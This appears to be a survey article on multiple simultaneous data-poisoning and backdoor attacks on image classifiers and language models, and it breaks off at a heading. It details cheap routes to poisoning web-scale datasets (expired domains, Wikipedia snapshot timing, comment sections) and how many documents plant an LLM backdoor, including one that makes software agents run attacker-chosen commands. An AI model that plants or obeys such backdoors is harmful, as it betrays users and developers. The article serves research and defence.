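# Simultaneous data-poisoning attacks and why testing defences one attack at a time falls short

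## What is a backdoor planted through training data, and what does it mean to plant several at once?

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some of these attacks ruin the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls them availability attacks and notes that they usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. It is harder to notice because a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

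Researchers have mostly studied backdoors by putting a single attack in the training set and testing a defence against it. But a training set gathered from many sources could contain poison from several attackers, or several kinds of poison from one attacker. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) call this the multi-attack setting in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*. They argue that it is more realistic than the single-attack setting for models trained on data from the internet.

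### One backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs for testing image classifiers. Its training set has 50,000 images, each 32 pixels square and labelled with one of ten categories, such as airplane, frog or truck. Suppose an attacker picks 500 images of things other than airplanes, puts a four-pixel checkerboard in the corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". Someone else then trains a classifier on the full set in the usual way. The classifier learns to tell frogs from trucks using the 49,500 untouched images, but it also learns from the altered ones that a checkerboard in the corner means "airplane". The attacker can now make it label a frog "airplane" by adding the same four pixels to the photograph.

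In this example, the checkerboard is the trigger, "airplane" is the target label, and the poisoning rate (the share of the training set the attacker altered) is 1%. The method goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used marks in the corner of handwritten digits and a yellow Post-it note on stop signs. Triggers need not be small patches. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a pair of reading glasses to fool face-recognition systems, and later attacks blend a faint pattern over the whole image or warp it slightly. In text, a single word can be the trigger.

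Because the attacker changed the labels, this is a dirty-label attack, and anyone who looked through the 500 images would see frogs labelled as airplanes. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. The attacker adds the trigger, such as faint wavy stripes, only to images of airplanes, and the model learns to associate the stripes with airplanes. Later the attacker adds the stripes to an image of a frog so that the model will classify it as an airplane. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work. They can also only use images of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, so a clean-label attack at a 1% poisoning rate would have to alter a tenth of them.

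Researchers measure the result with clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. ASR is the share of triggered test images that the model gives the target label, leaving out images that already belonged to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them airplanes, so the ASR in the example is a share of 9,000. Not every paper states this exclusion. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), for example, defines ASR as the fraction of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Taken literally, that definition would give a perfect classifier with no backdoor an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10. ASR also depends on the strength of the trigger at test time. Alex and colleagues double the strength of their blended patterns when they measure ASR.

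Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write the training of such a model as two tasks learned together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[L(f_\theta(x_c),\,y_c)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[L(f_\theta(x_b),\,y_b)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\theta$ its weights. The loss $L$ grows as the prediction for an image $x$ gets further from its label $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. $D_c$ holds the clean images (49,500 in the example) and $D_b$ the poisoned ones (500). The person training the classifier doesn't see this division, so they minimise the loss over all the images, which also teaches the classifier the backdoor.

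### Several backdoors

With $m$ triggers, the poisoned set becomes a union of $m$ separate subsets, $D_b^1$ to $D_b^m$. Each has its own trigger and its own labels, and the single backdoor term becomes a sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[L(f_\theta(x_c),\,y_c)\big] \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{D_b^k}\big[L(f_\theta(x_b^k),\,y_b^k)\big]$$

The model learns one clean task and $m$ backdoor tasks with the same weights. Ordinary training averages the loss over all examples, so each task's loss counts in proportion to its share of the data, although Li and colleagues write the terms as if they counted equally. With ten attacks at 1% each, the clean task's loss is multiplied by 0.90 and each backdoor task's loss by 0.01. An attack's own poisoning rate therefore sets how strongly training reinforces its backdoor, while the total poisoning rate, here 10%, is the sum over all the attacks.

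The formula describes parallel poisoning, in which several attacks poison separate examples in one training set and the victim trains once on the whole set. Treating the poisoned subsets as separate is a fair approximation for attackers who do not know of each other, because two attackers who each picked 500 CIFAR-10 images at random would have only about five in common.

In sequential poisoning the attacks arrive one after another, with further training after each. The first attacker poisons some images and a model learns from the result. The next attacker poisons other images, still clean until then, and training continues from the existing weights instead of starting afresh. Li and colleagues have in mind people who download a pre-trained model, already poisoned, and fine-tune it on data of their own. (Their overview describes sequential attackers as stacking triggers on the same images,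 but their formal definition keeps the images apart.)

Hybrid poisoning puts several triggers on the same image. For example, one attacker might blend four patterns into each poisoned image and give all these images the same target label. Whether this plants several backdoors is debatable. Alex and colleagues point out that a set of triggers on one image could just as well count as a single, more complex trigger. Their own tests allow at most one trigger per image.

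Attackers may also agree or differ about the target label. Li and colleagues test three arrangements:

- All2One, where every trigger leads to the same label.
- All2All, where a trigger moves each image to the next class in the list, so that the target depends on what the image shows.
- All2Random, where the target labels are random, as for attackers with no common aim.

Alex and colleagues choose each attack's target label at random and allow repeats, so two attacks in their tests can have the same target.

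### Two ways to set the amount of poison

An experimenter who compares one attack with ten has to decide how much poison each gets. Under a fixed per-attack budget, every attack keeps its full poisoning rate and the total grows with the number of attacks. Under a fixed total budget, a constant amount of poison is divided among them. On CIFAR-10 the two designs could look like this:

| Design | One attack alone | Ten attacks together |
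|---|---|---|
| Fixed per-attack budget (1% each) | 500 poisoned images | 10 × 500 = 5,000 |
| Fixed total budget (10% in all) | 5,000 poisoned images | 10 × 500 = 5,000 |

The right-hand column is the same in both rows. Two teams could train on identical poisoned data and still report different effects of "adding attacks", because they compare their results with different single-attack runs.

Alex and colleagues give each attack a fixed budget. Their CIFAR-10 attacks use 25 to 1,500 images each and together poison about 8% of the training set. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar set-up for language models, with three trigger phrases at 3% each. When Li and colleagues compare one trigger with ten, they keep the total at 10% in both cases, so the ten triggers share it.

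Each design leaves a different explanation open. Suppose a defence stops one attack but fails against ten. If the budget per attack is fixed, the cause may be the variety of triggers or simply the tenfold increase in poison. That increase could matter for filtering defences, which remove suspected training examples and retrain the model on the rest. One of them, Spectral Signatures, discards a fixed 15% of the data, so it can wrongly discard many clean examples and still remove all the poison when 1% of the data is poisoned, but far fewer when 10% is. If the total budget is fixed, the amount of poison stays the same, but each backdoor has a tenth of the examples it had alone. If its success rate drops, the other triggers may have interfered with it, or it may just have had too little data.

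A fixed budget per attack better suits attackers who don't know about each other, since none of them would poison fewer images to allow for the others. A fixed total budget suits a single attacker who can poison only a limited number of images and has to divide them among several methods.

### What else goes by the name "multi-trigger"

Papers use "multi-trigger" in conflicting ways. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in small add-on modules for language models, uses the term for several triggers that each work alone. Li and colleagues use it the same way for parallel and sequential attacks. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for removing backdoors from language models, uses it for triggers that work only when they all appear together.

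Triggers that work only together form a single backdoor with a compound trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a model that names the emotion in a message. The word "instantly" goes into the instruction and the word "frankly" into the message, and the model should answer "joy" only if both are present. Because a model trained only on such examples might react to either word alone, the researchers added "negative" examples that contain only some of the trigger words and keep the right answer. With $n$ words, each tied to its own part of the prompt, there are $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations to cover. Ordinary users seldom trigger such a backdoor by accident, which makes it harder to notice. But altering any one of the words in an input stops the backdoor from working, whereas a model with several independent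 backdoors still responds to the other triggers.

A backdoor can also have interchangeable triggers. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022), each of N target classes has M triggers, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. There is no sharp line between this and several independent backdoors that share a target label. But here one attacker makes all the triggers by the same method, hiding ordinary pictures from the target class inside other images, so a defence that catches one may well catch the rest. The attacker in *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) has a single target label but uses different kinds of trigger, each with its own poisoned subset, which is much closer to what unrelated attackers would produce.

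Finally, one attack can have many target labels. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, aimed a single attack at all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger image collection. In one version, the trigger is a grid of 30 black or white squares that encodes the class the attacker wants. Classes that a neural network represents similarly get similar codes, so poison aimed at one class also helps the attack on similar classes. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) instead uses a trained generator that produces a trigger for any target label. Both methods depend on one attacker designing the whole attack. Attackers who poison the same data independently have no common code, so any help their attacks give one another is accidental.

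### What attackers and defenders can do

Under the usual assumptions for simultaneous poisoning, as Alex and colleagues state them, the attackers can change images and labels in part of the training set, but they do not know the model's architecture, the training algorithm or its settings. The defender receives the data from outside and cannot check it all by hand, but controls every detail of training. The defender also has a few examples known to be clean. Alex and colleagues use 250 in their experiments, which is half a percent of the CIFAR-10 training set.

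Other papers make different assumptions about the attacker's access. Hou and colleagues let the attacker see the entire training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who sees neither the model nor any of the victim's data, and this attacker still needed only about 50 poisoned examples among roughly 600,000 to reach an ASR above 90%. At the other extreme, Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker is the company that trains the model for the user. The company can change the training procedure at will or set the weights by hand, and the user can only check the finished model's accuracy on held-back data. Huang and colleagues likewise assume a dishonest supplier of language models.

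These differences determine which defences are possible. A defender who has the poisoned data can look for suspicious examples, remove them and retrain the model. A defender who has only the finished model must find the backdoors in its weights or behaviour, usually without knowing how many there are.

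## Could several attackers really poison the same training set?

Large training sets come mostly from the open web, where anyone can publish, so several parties can try to poison the same one. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, already contained pages from three separate anti-AI projects. But there seems to be no public case of a deployed model with backdoors from several independent attackers.

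### Ways in

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, with a caption for each. People who want to train on them download the images themselves, sometimes years later, and by then some of the domains have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain decides which images later users will get. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what this would cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. For $1,000, the shares were at least these:

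| Dataset | Released | Share for $1,000 | Number of images (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.61% | 600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Building these lists takes so long that COYO-700M already pointed to expired domains on the day it came out. The researchers bought a few domains from each list, served no images from them, and logged over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

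They also tested whether such images would affect a trained model. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) and left the captions unchanged. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture in 60% of cases. This kind of poisoning causes an error on one particular picture and needs no trigger.

Their second method costs nothing. Developers usually get Wikipedia's text from official snapshots, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by copying the articles in a known order. An attacker can predict when an article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. Even if an editor undoes the change minutes later, it stays in the snapshot. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.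 Bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

After the researchers' warning, six datasets began to supply cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader check that an image is unchanged from the original. The most popular download tool can now run this check. But the check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large collections released after the warning have no hashes.

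Attackers could also poison training data through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. They then replaced existing comments in the archived copies with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the filters of an open dataset, Dolma 3. Overall, they estimated that an attempt on a random page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

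At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, about 6,300 comments would be enough if every one landed on a page the crawler visits. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection could make this harder.

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

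The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, this is an enormous amount of text, so large models looked harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got more text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish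 after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The results were similar in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. There the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

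The pretraining results cover only simple behaviours: writing gibberish and, in a further test, switching from English to German. More complex behaviours may need more poison. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, so the number needed is unlikely to be 250 in every case.

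These experiments did not test many attackers at once, so what a constant count means for the number of attackers is an inference. If poison could make up 0.1% of the training text before anyone noticed, and each attack took 420,000 tokens, about 28 attacks would fit in the text for the 600-million-parameter model and about 620 in the text for the 13-billion-parameter model. If each attack instead needed a fixed percentage of the text, the same number would fit at both sizes, and each attacker would have to supply over 20 times as much text for the larger model.

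As datasets grow, each attacker needs about the same amount of poison but has more places on the web to put it, so more parties could carry out an attack. This assumes that the backdoors do not interfere with each other and that getting a document past the filters does not become much harder.

### Who would do it, and who already has?

Artists who object to AI companies using their work have a motive to poison training sets, and they have a tool for doing it. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a program that makes small changes to a picture of, say, a dog. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, but an image generator represents it internally much as it would a cat. Because the caption still says "dog", a generator trained on about 100 such pictures tends to draw a cat when asked for a dog. The program was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, though that figure doesn't measure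 how many altered pictures have ended up in training sets. Its makers want to give companies a reason to respect artists' decisions to opt out of AI training.

This attack is poisoning but not strictly a backdoor, because ordinary users also see the effect when they use the word "dog".

The Nightshade researchers also tested what happens when many people attack one model. With 100 pictures each, they turned "dog" into "cat" and "fantasy art" into "impressionism". Asked for a dog in fantasy art, the model drew a cat in an impressionist style, so the two attacks worked side by side. Then they added more targets, again with 100 pictures each, and measured how well the model's images matched the prompts:

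| Poisoned concepts | Match with the prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.21 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.20 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, even images for unrelated prompts such as "a person" were visibly worse. But each attack added the same number of poisoned images, so the total grew with the number of attacks. At 500 concepts it reached 50,000, while the researchers' standard set-up for this model used only 100,000 clean images. The amount of poison may have done as much damage as the number of attacks. A developer is also unlikely to release a model that draws noise, so attackers who want to stay hidden have reason to worry if too many others poison the same model.

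Other campaigns aim at the crawlers that collect text for language models. Poison Fountain is a service that produces an endless supply of faulty code and text, and website owners can direct crawlers to it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported its launch and its stated aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Nepenthes, released a year earlier, traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time, and like Poison Fountain it doesn't use a trigger.

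Zhang and colleagues searched for this material in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. They also searched part of FineWeb, a widely used dataset for training language models, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. They did not train any models on this material, so its effect is unknown.

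These numbers are a poor guide to how many independent attackers there are, because every website that joins Poison Fountain passes on material from the same developer's generator. Zhang and colleagues checked only one independent Poison Fountain site, and it did not appear in Common Crawl.

Two incidents involved deployed systems, but neither was a backdoor. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because conversations with trolls had led it to post offensive messages, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on current web pages, so a false page may cause an error without entering a training set.

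The evidence is weaker for criminals and states. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware and take over email accounts, so they know the method. But Carlini and colleagues found no sign of deliberate poisoning when they checked two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* warns that language models may take in what troll farms publish, but this is a general concern about training data, and the paper documents no particular attack.

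A marketing department might also want a model to prefer its company's brand. Graf and colleagues planted such preferences, including one for Citroën over Renault. Data owners might use a backdoor as a watermark. If a company's model reacts to a trigger that exists only in the owner's files, the company probably trained on them.

The attackers need not know about each other. In *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, one party poisons the data to help another attack the finished model.

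A single attacker might also use several methods to improve the odds that one of them works, as Alex and colleagues point out. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed the filters behind C4, an older web dataset, but only 13.0% passed those behind FineWeb and 0.1% those behind DCLM-baseline, a third dataset. An attacker who doesn't know which filters a company uses therefore has good reason to vary the poison.

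### Would they poison the same examples?

Attackers who choose at random will mostly choose different examples. Suppose one attacker poisons 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Any image that a second attacker picks then has a 1 in 100 chance of being among them. The second attacker picks 500, so the expected overlap is

$$500 \times \frac{500}{50{,}000} = 5.$$

The actual number will nearly always lie between one and ten. With ten such attackers, the probability that an image picked by one is not picked by any of the other nine is $0.99^9$, or about 91%. Each attacker would still be the only one to pick about 457 of its 500 images.

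Collisions are even rarer in a web-scale dataset. If two attackers each controlled 1,000 random images in LAION-400M, they would have about a 1 in 400 chance of sharing any.

Real attackers don't choose images at random. Two clean-label attackers with the same target class in CIFAR-10 must both choose from that class's 5,000 images, which raises the expected overlap from 5 to 50. Two people might also comment on the same popular page or edit the same Wikipedia article. But a domain has only one owner at a time, so two attackers who buy domains cannot alter the same image address. Attackers who publish their own pages don't alter each other's documents either. Alex and colleagues' assumption of at most one trigger per image looks reasonable for most independent attacks, but less reasonable for attacks through comments and shared pages.

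### How much do filtering and later training remove?

In Graf and colleagues' test, filters removed all but 5.5% of the poisoned pages that had survived conversion to plain text. Basic rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left.

But pages with their ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%. This kind of filtering shrinks the clean data almost as much as the poison, so the poisoning rate hardly changes. It does cut the number of poisoned documents, and if Souly and colleagues are right that the number matters rather than the rate, every attacker has to post many more to make up for it.

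Code gets through filters far more easily. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters behind the training data of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Yet about two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples they checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. The test assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's training data comes from. The team also tried three published poisoning attacks known to work on models, and the poisoned samples passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals.

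Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, mainly hurts attackers who reuse the same text. The blogger's trap served the same few pages under many addresses, so deduplication cut its 179 archived pages to 55. Poison Fountain and Nepenthes generate new text each time, and together they lost only 16 of their 525 pages.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removes the signal from gibberish attacks, the kind that Souly and colleagues used for their main result. But about two thirds of false claims survived, probably because a faithful paraphrase preserves the claim.

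The Nightshade researchers tried to filter out images that did not match their captions. Their filter caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Enough poison remained that the attack's success rate fell by less than four percentage points.

Poison that gets past the filters can still fade in later training. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor weaken slowly as they continued training on clean text. The Nightshade attack lasted better. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still gave the wrong image 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

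Results are mixed for language models that are later trained into assistants. Graf and colleagues measured how often a model favoured the attacker's brand. Poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised this rate by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, but only 2.6 points of the increase remained after fine-tuning on clean instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, so the larger models recovered better in this study.

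Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a real backdoor, which was stronger in larger models. They also poisoned 0.1% of the text, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and then trained the models on clean data to work as software agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared, and it survived every stage of clean training. The largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for about 92% of the test prompts with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, and for about 10% with the other.

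The difference may come from the data used in clean fine-tuning. That data includes many ordinary questions, which could correct a planted opinion, but it seldom includes an attacker's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn its response to the trigger.

An attack at a poisoning rate of 0.1% uses about 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues also tested much lower rates, and their largest model still occasionally produced the command when the poisoning rate was 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' attack.

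*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning software agents on clean data substantially reduced the success of the backdoor attack. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, could then preserve the remaining backdoor and sometimes strengthened it.

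## Can one image classifier learn many backdoors without losing accuracy?

In most tests so far, classifiers trained on data with five to ten attacks at once learned most of the backdoors, and their clean accuracy was usually within one percentage point of classifiers with a single backdoor. The main evidence comes from Alex and colleagues, who give each attack a fixed poisoning budget, and from Li and colleagues, who divide a fixed total budget among the attacks. The backdoors became unreliable when each attack had only a few dozen poisoned images, and clean accuracy sometimes fell further when the target label depended on what the image showed.

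### Seven attacks, each with its full budget

Alex and colleagues used seven attacks:

- Patch puts a four-pixel checkerboard in the corner of the image.
- Single-pixel changes one pixel in the corner.
- Blend-random mixes in a faint layer of random noise.
- Blend-pattern mixes in a faint pattern of dimples.
- Sinusoid adds faint stripes to images of the target class.
- Narcissus adds a pattern that the attacker has optimised beforehand, so that very few poisoned images are enough.
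- Frequency adds peaks to the image's frequency spectrum, which act as a fine texture.

Sinusoid and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, and the other five change the labels.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on three small datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes of unequal size) and Imagenette (about 9,500 training photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They used Narcissus only on CIFAR-10, because its trigger is hard to optimise for images of varying size. They left the single-pixel attack out of Imagenette and ImageNet-1k, where one pixel is a tiny part of the picture. They therefore used seven attacks on CIFAR-10, six on GTSRB, and five each on Imagenette and ImageNet-1k.

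Each of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks had a random target label from ten classes. The chance that all seven labels differed is about 6%, so at least two attacks probably shared a label.

Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of the training set on CIFAR-10, 10% on GTSRB, 9% on Imagenette and 0.28% on ImageNet. The researchers adjusted the attacks to each dataset so that a model would learn them. On Imagenette, for instance, they enlarged the patch to 32 pixels and put it on 5% of the images. The results therefore show that a model can hold several working backdoors, but they don't show how often real attackers would choose settings that work.

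The rates listed for the individual attacks add up to the stated totals on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, they add up to 6.05% (1% for each of six attacks and 0.05% for Narcissus), but the stated total is 8%. Alex and colleagues also mention a 3% rate (1,500 images) on CIFAR-10 that is missing from the list. If one of the six attacks used 3%, the total would be 8.05%, so the mistake is probably in the list.

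In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for single attacks and the second is for all the attacks together. ImageNet has only the second. All figures are percentages and come from models trained without any defence.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean accuracy** | 91.89 → 91.76 | 97.63 → 97.09 | 91.02 → 90.85 | 57.99 |
| **Mean ASR** | 79.20 → 81.12 | 74.41 → 89.24 | 74.04 → 72.81 | 88.57 |
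| Patch | 92.93 → 91.58 | 90.37 → 93.22 | 71.75 → 49.66 | 91.20 |
| Single-pixel | 67.12 → 34.97 | 1.00 → 93.11 | – | – |
| Blend-random | 99.99 → 99.27 | 98.50 → 99.74 | 72.66 → 71.16 | 99.10 |
| Blend-pattern | 99.88 → 96.74 | 99.96 → 100.00 | 94.90 → 95.53 | 92.45 |
| Sinusoid | 18.90 → 45.36 | 56.95 → 49.36 | 79.35 → 56.51 | 68.10 |
| Narcissus | 75.60 → 99.93 | – | – | – |
| Frequency | 99.97 → 99.98 | 99.67 → 100.00 | 51.53 → 91.18 | 92.00 |

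Clean accuracy fell by 0.13 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.54 on GTSRB and 0.17 on Imagenette, compared with the average for single-attack models. The CIFAR-10 figure understates the drop because one unusual run lowers the single-attack average. The model with only the Narcissus backdoor had a clean accuracy of 87.57%, while the other six had between 92.11% and 92.89%. Its 25 altered images seem unlikely to have done so much damage. When the researchers retrained after a defence that failed to remove the backdoor, clean accuracy was 93.07%, so the low figure was probably due to chance. Without the Narcissus run, the single-attack average is 92.61% and the drop is 0.85 points.

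That is still small, and some of it may be noise. The six single-attack models on GTSRB differ from each other by up to three points, and the tables give one figure per condition with no margin of error.

The ImageNet result cannot show whether the backdoors reduced accuracy. Alex and colleagues describe the loss as insubstantial, but they report neither an unpoisoned model nor a single-attack model for comparison. They also stopped training early to save computing time, which lowers accuracy by itself. The result does show that a backdoor can work with very few poisoned images in a large dataset. The dimple pattern was on 0.02% of the images, or about 240, and reached an ASR of 92.45%.

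With all the attacks present, 16 of the 23 backdoors in the table had an ASR above 90%. The weakest was the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, at 34.97%. Some individual attacks changed much more than the averages did. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack hardly worked alone but succeeded when the other attacks were present. This accounts for the whole rise in the GTSRB mean, since the mean for the other five attacks fell slightly, from 89.09% to 88.46%.

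The extra backdoors did visibly affect training. When several attacks were present, the average training loss often jumped abruptly, for example in the second and twenty-first passes through the CIFAR-10 data, and then settled again. The finished model's accuracy does not show these jumps.

### Ten triggers sharing one budget

Li and colleagues planted ten triggers in parallel, all with changed labels. Some resemble those above, such as the single pixel, the checkerboard and the stripes. Others include a photo filter, a slight warping of the image and a "dynamic" trigger that varies from image to image. In their main comparison, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a total poisoning rate of 10% and the same target label for all ten triggers.

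| | Poisoned images per trigger | Clean accuracy | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger per model (average of ten models) | 5,000 | 93.11% | 97.96% |
| Ten triggers in one model | 500 | 92.88% | 97.95% |

Both designs leave the same number of clean images, so the 0.23-point difference in clean accuracy reflects the variety of triggers, not the amount of poison.

Ten backdoors with 500 images each worked about as well as single backdoors with 5,000, but the triggers may still have interfered with each other. If a trigger needed 100 images on its own and 300 when nine others were present, it would succeed in both rows of the table, so the success rates would not reveal the interference.

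Li and colleagues found the limit of the parallel attack by repeating it with less poison on four networks: ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 (a network for devices with little computing power) and two vision transformers (a newer design) already trained on other images. The table gives the mean ASR over all ten triggers and four networks.

| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | Same target for all | Next class in the list | Random targets |
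|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

Even with a shared target, the mean ASR fell to 33.25% when each trigger had ten images. The dynamic trigger still reached 90.28%, but one of the weaker triggers, a smooth pattern over the whole image, reached only 1.81%. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to the strength of the individual triggers, not to competition between them. That seems plausible for so few images, but they compared the results with single triggers only at the 10% rate, so they cannot rule out competition.

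Neither study's tables include a model trained on clean data alone, but these runs help fill that gap. At a total poisoning rate of 0.2%, only 100 of the 50,000 images carry a trigger, so the model is close to an unpoisoned one. Raising the rate to 10% lowered average clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in each setting, from 95.94% to 95.69% with a shared target, from 95.51% to 95.11% with next-class targets and from 96.15% to 95.30% with random targets.

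But the averages include two pre-trained transformers, which hardly lost any accuracy. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.66% with next-class targets, 2.2 points below its result with a shared target. Once the model detects the trigger, it can ignore the object in the picture if the target is shared, but it still has to recognise the object if the target is the next class. MobileNet-V2 lost only 0.12 points in the same comparison, so part of ResNet-18's drop may be due to chance.

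The losses were larger in a harder test with 26,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes. With next-class targets, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 80.0% at a total poisoning rate of 1% to 75.5% at 10%. With a shared target, it fell from 78.5% to 76.9%, and with random targets it rose slightly. The transformer lost at most 0.6 percentage points with any of the three target arrangements. It had learned to recognise objects before it saw the poisoned data, which may have protected it.

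With random targets on CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate, eight of the ten triggers had an ASR of at least 88%, but the checkerboard reached only 51.61% and Adv, a slightly altered version of it, only 41.76%. When these two triggers had the same target, each reached nearly 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns like these. A more specific explanation is that the model could not reliably tell the two apart and often predicted one trigger's target when shown the other, which would also explain why their rates add up to a little under 100%.

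(This reading assumes that each trigger had one random target. Li and colleagues' formula draws a new random label for every poisoned image, but no model could predict such labels on new images, and several triggers reached almost 100%.)

### Why ordinary accuracy survives

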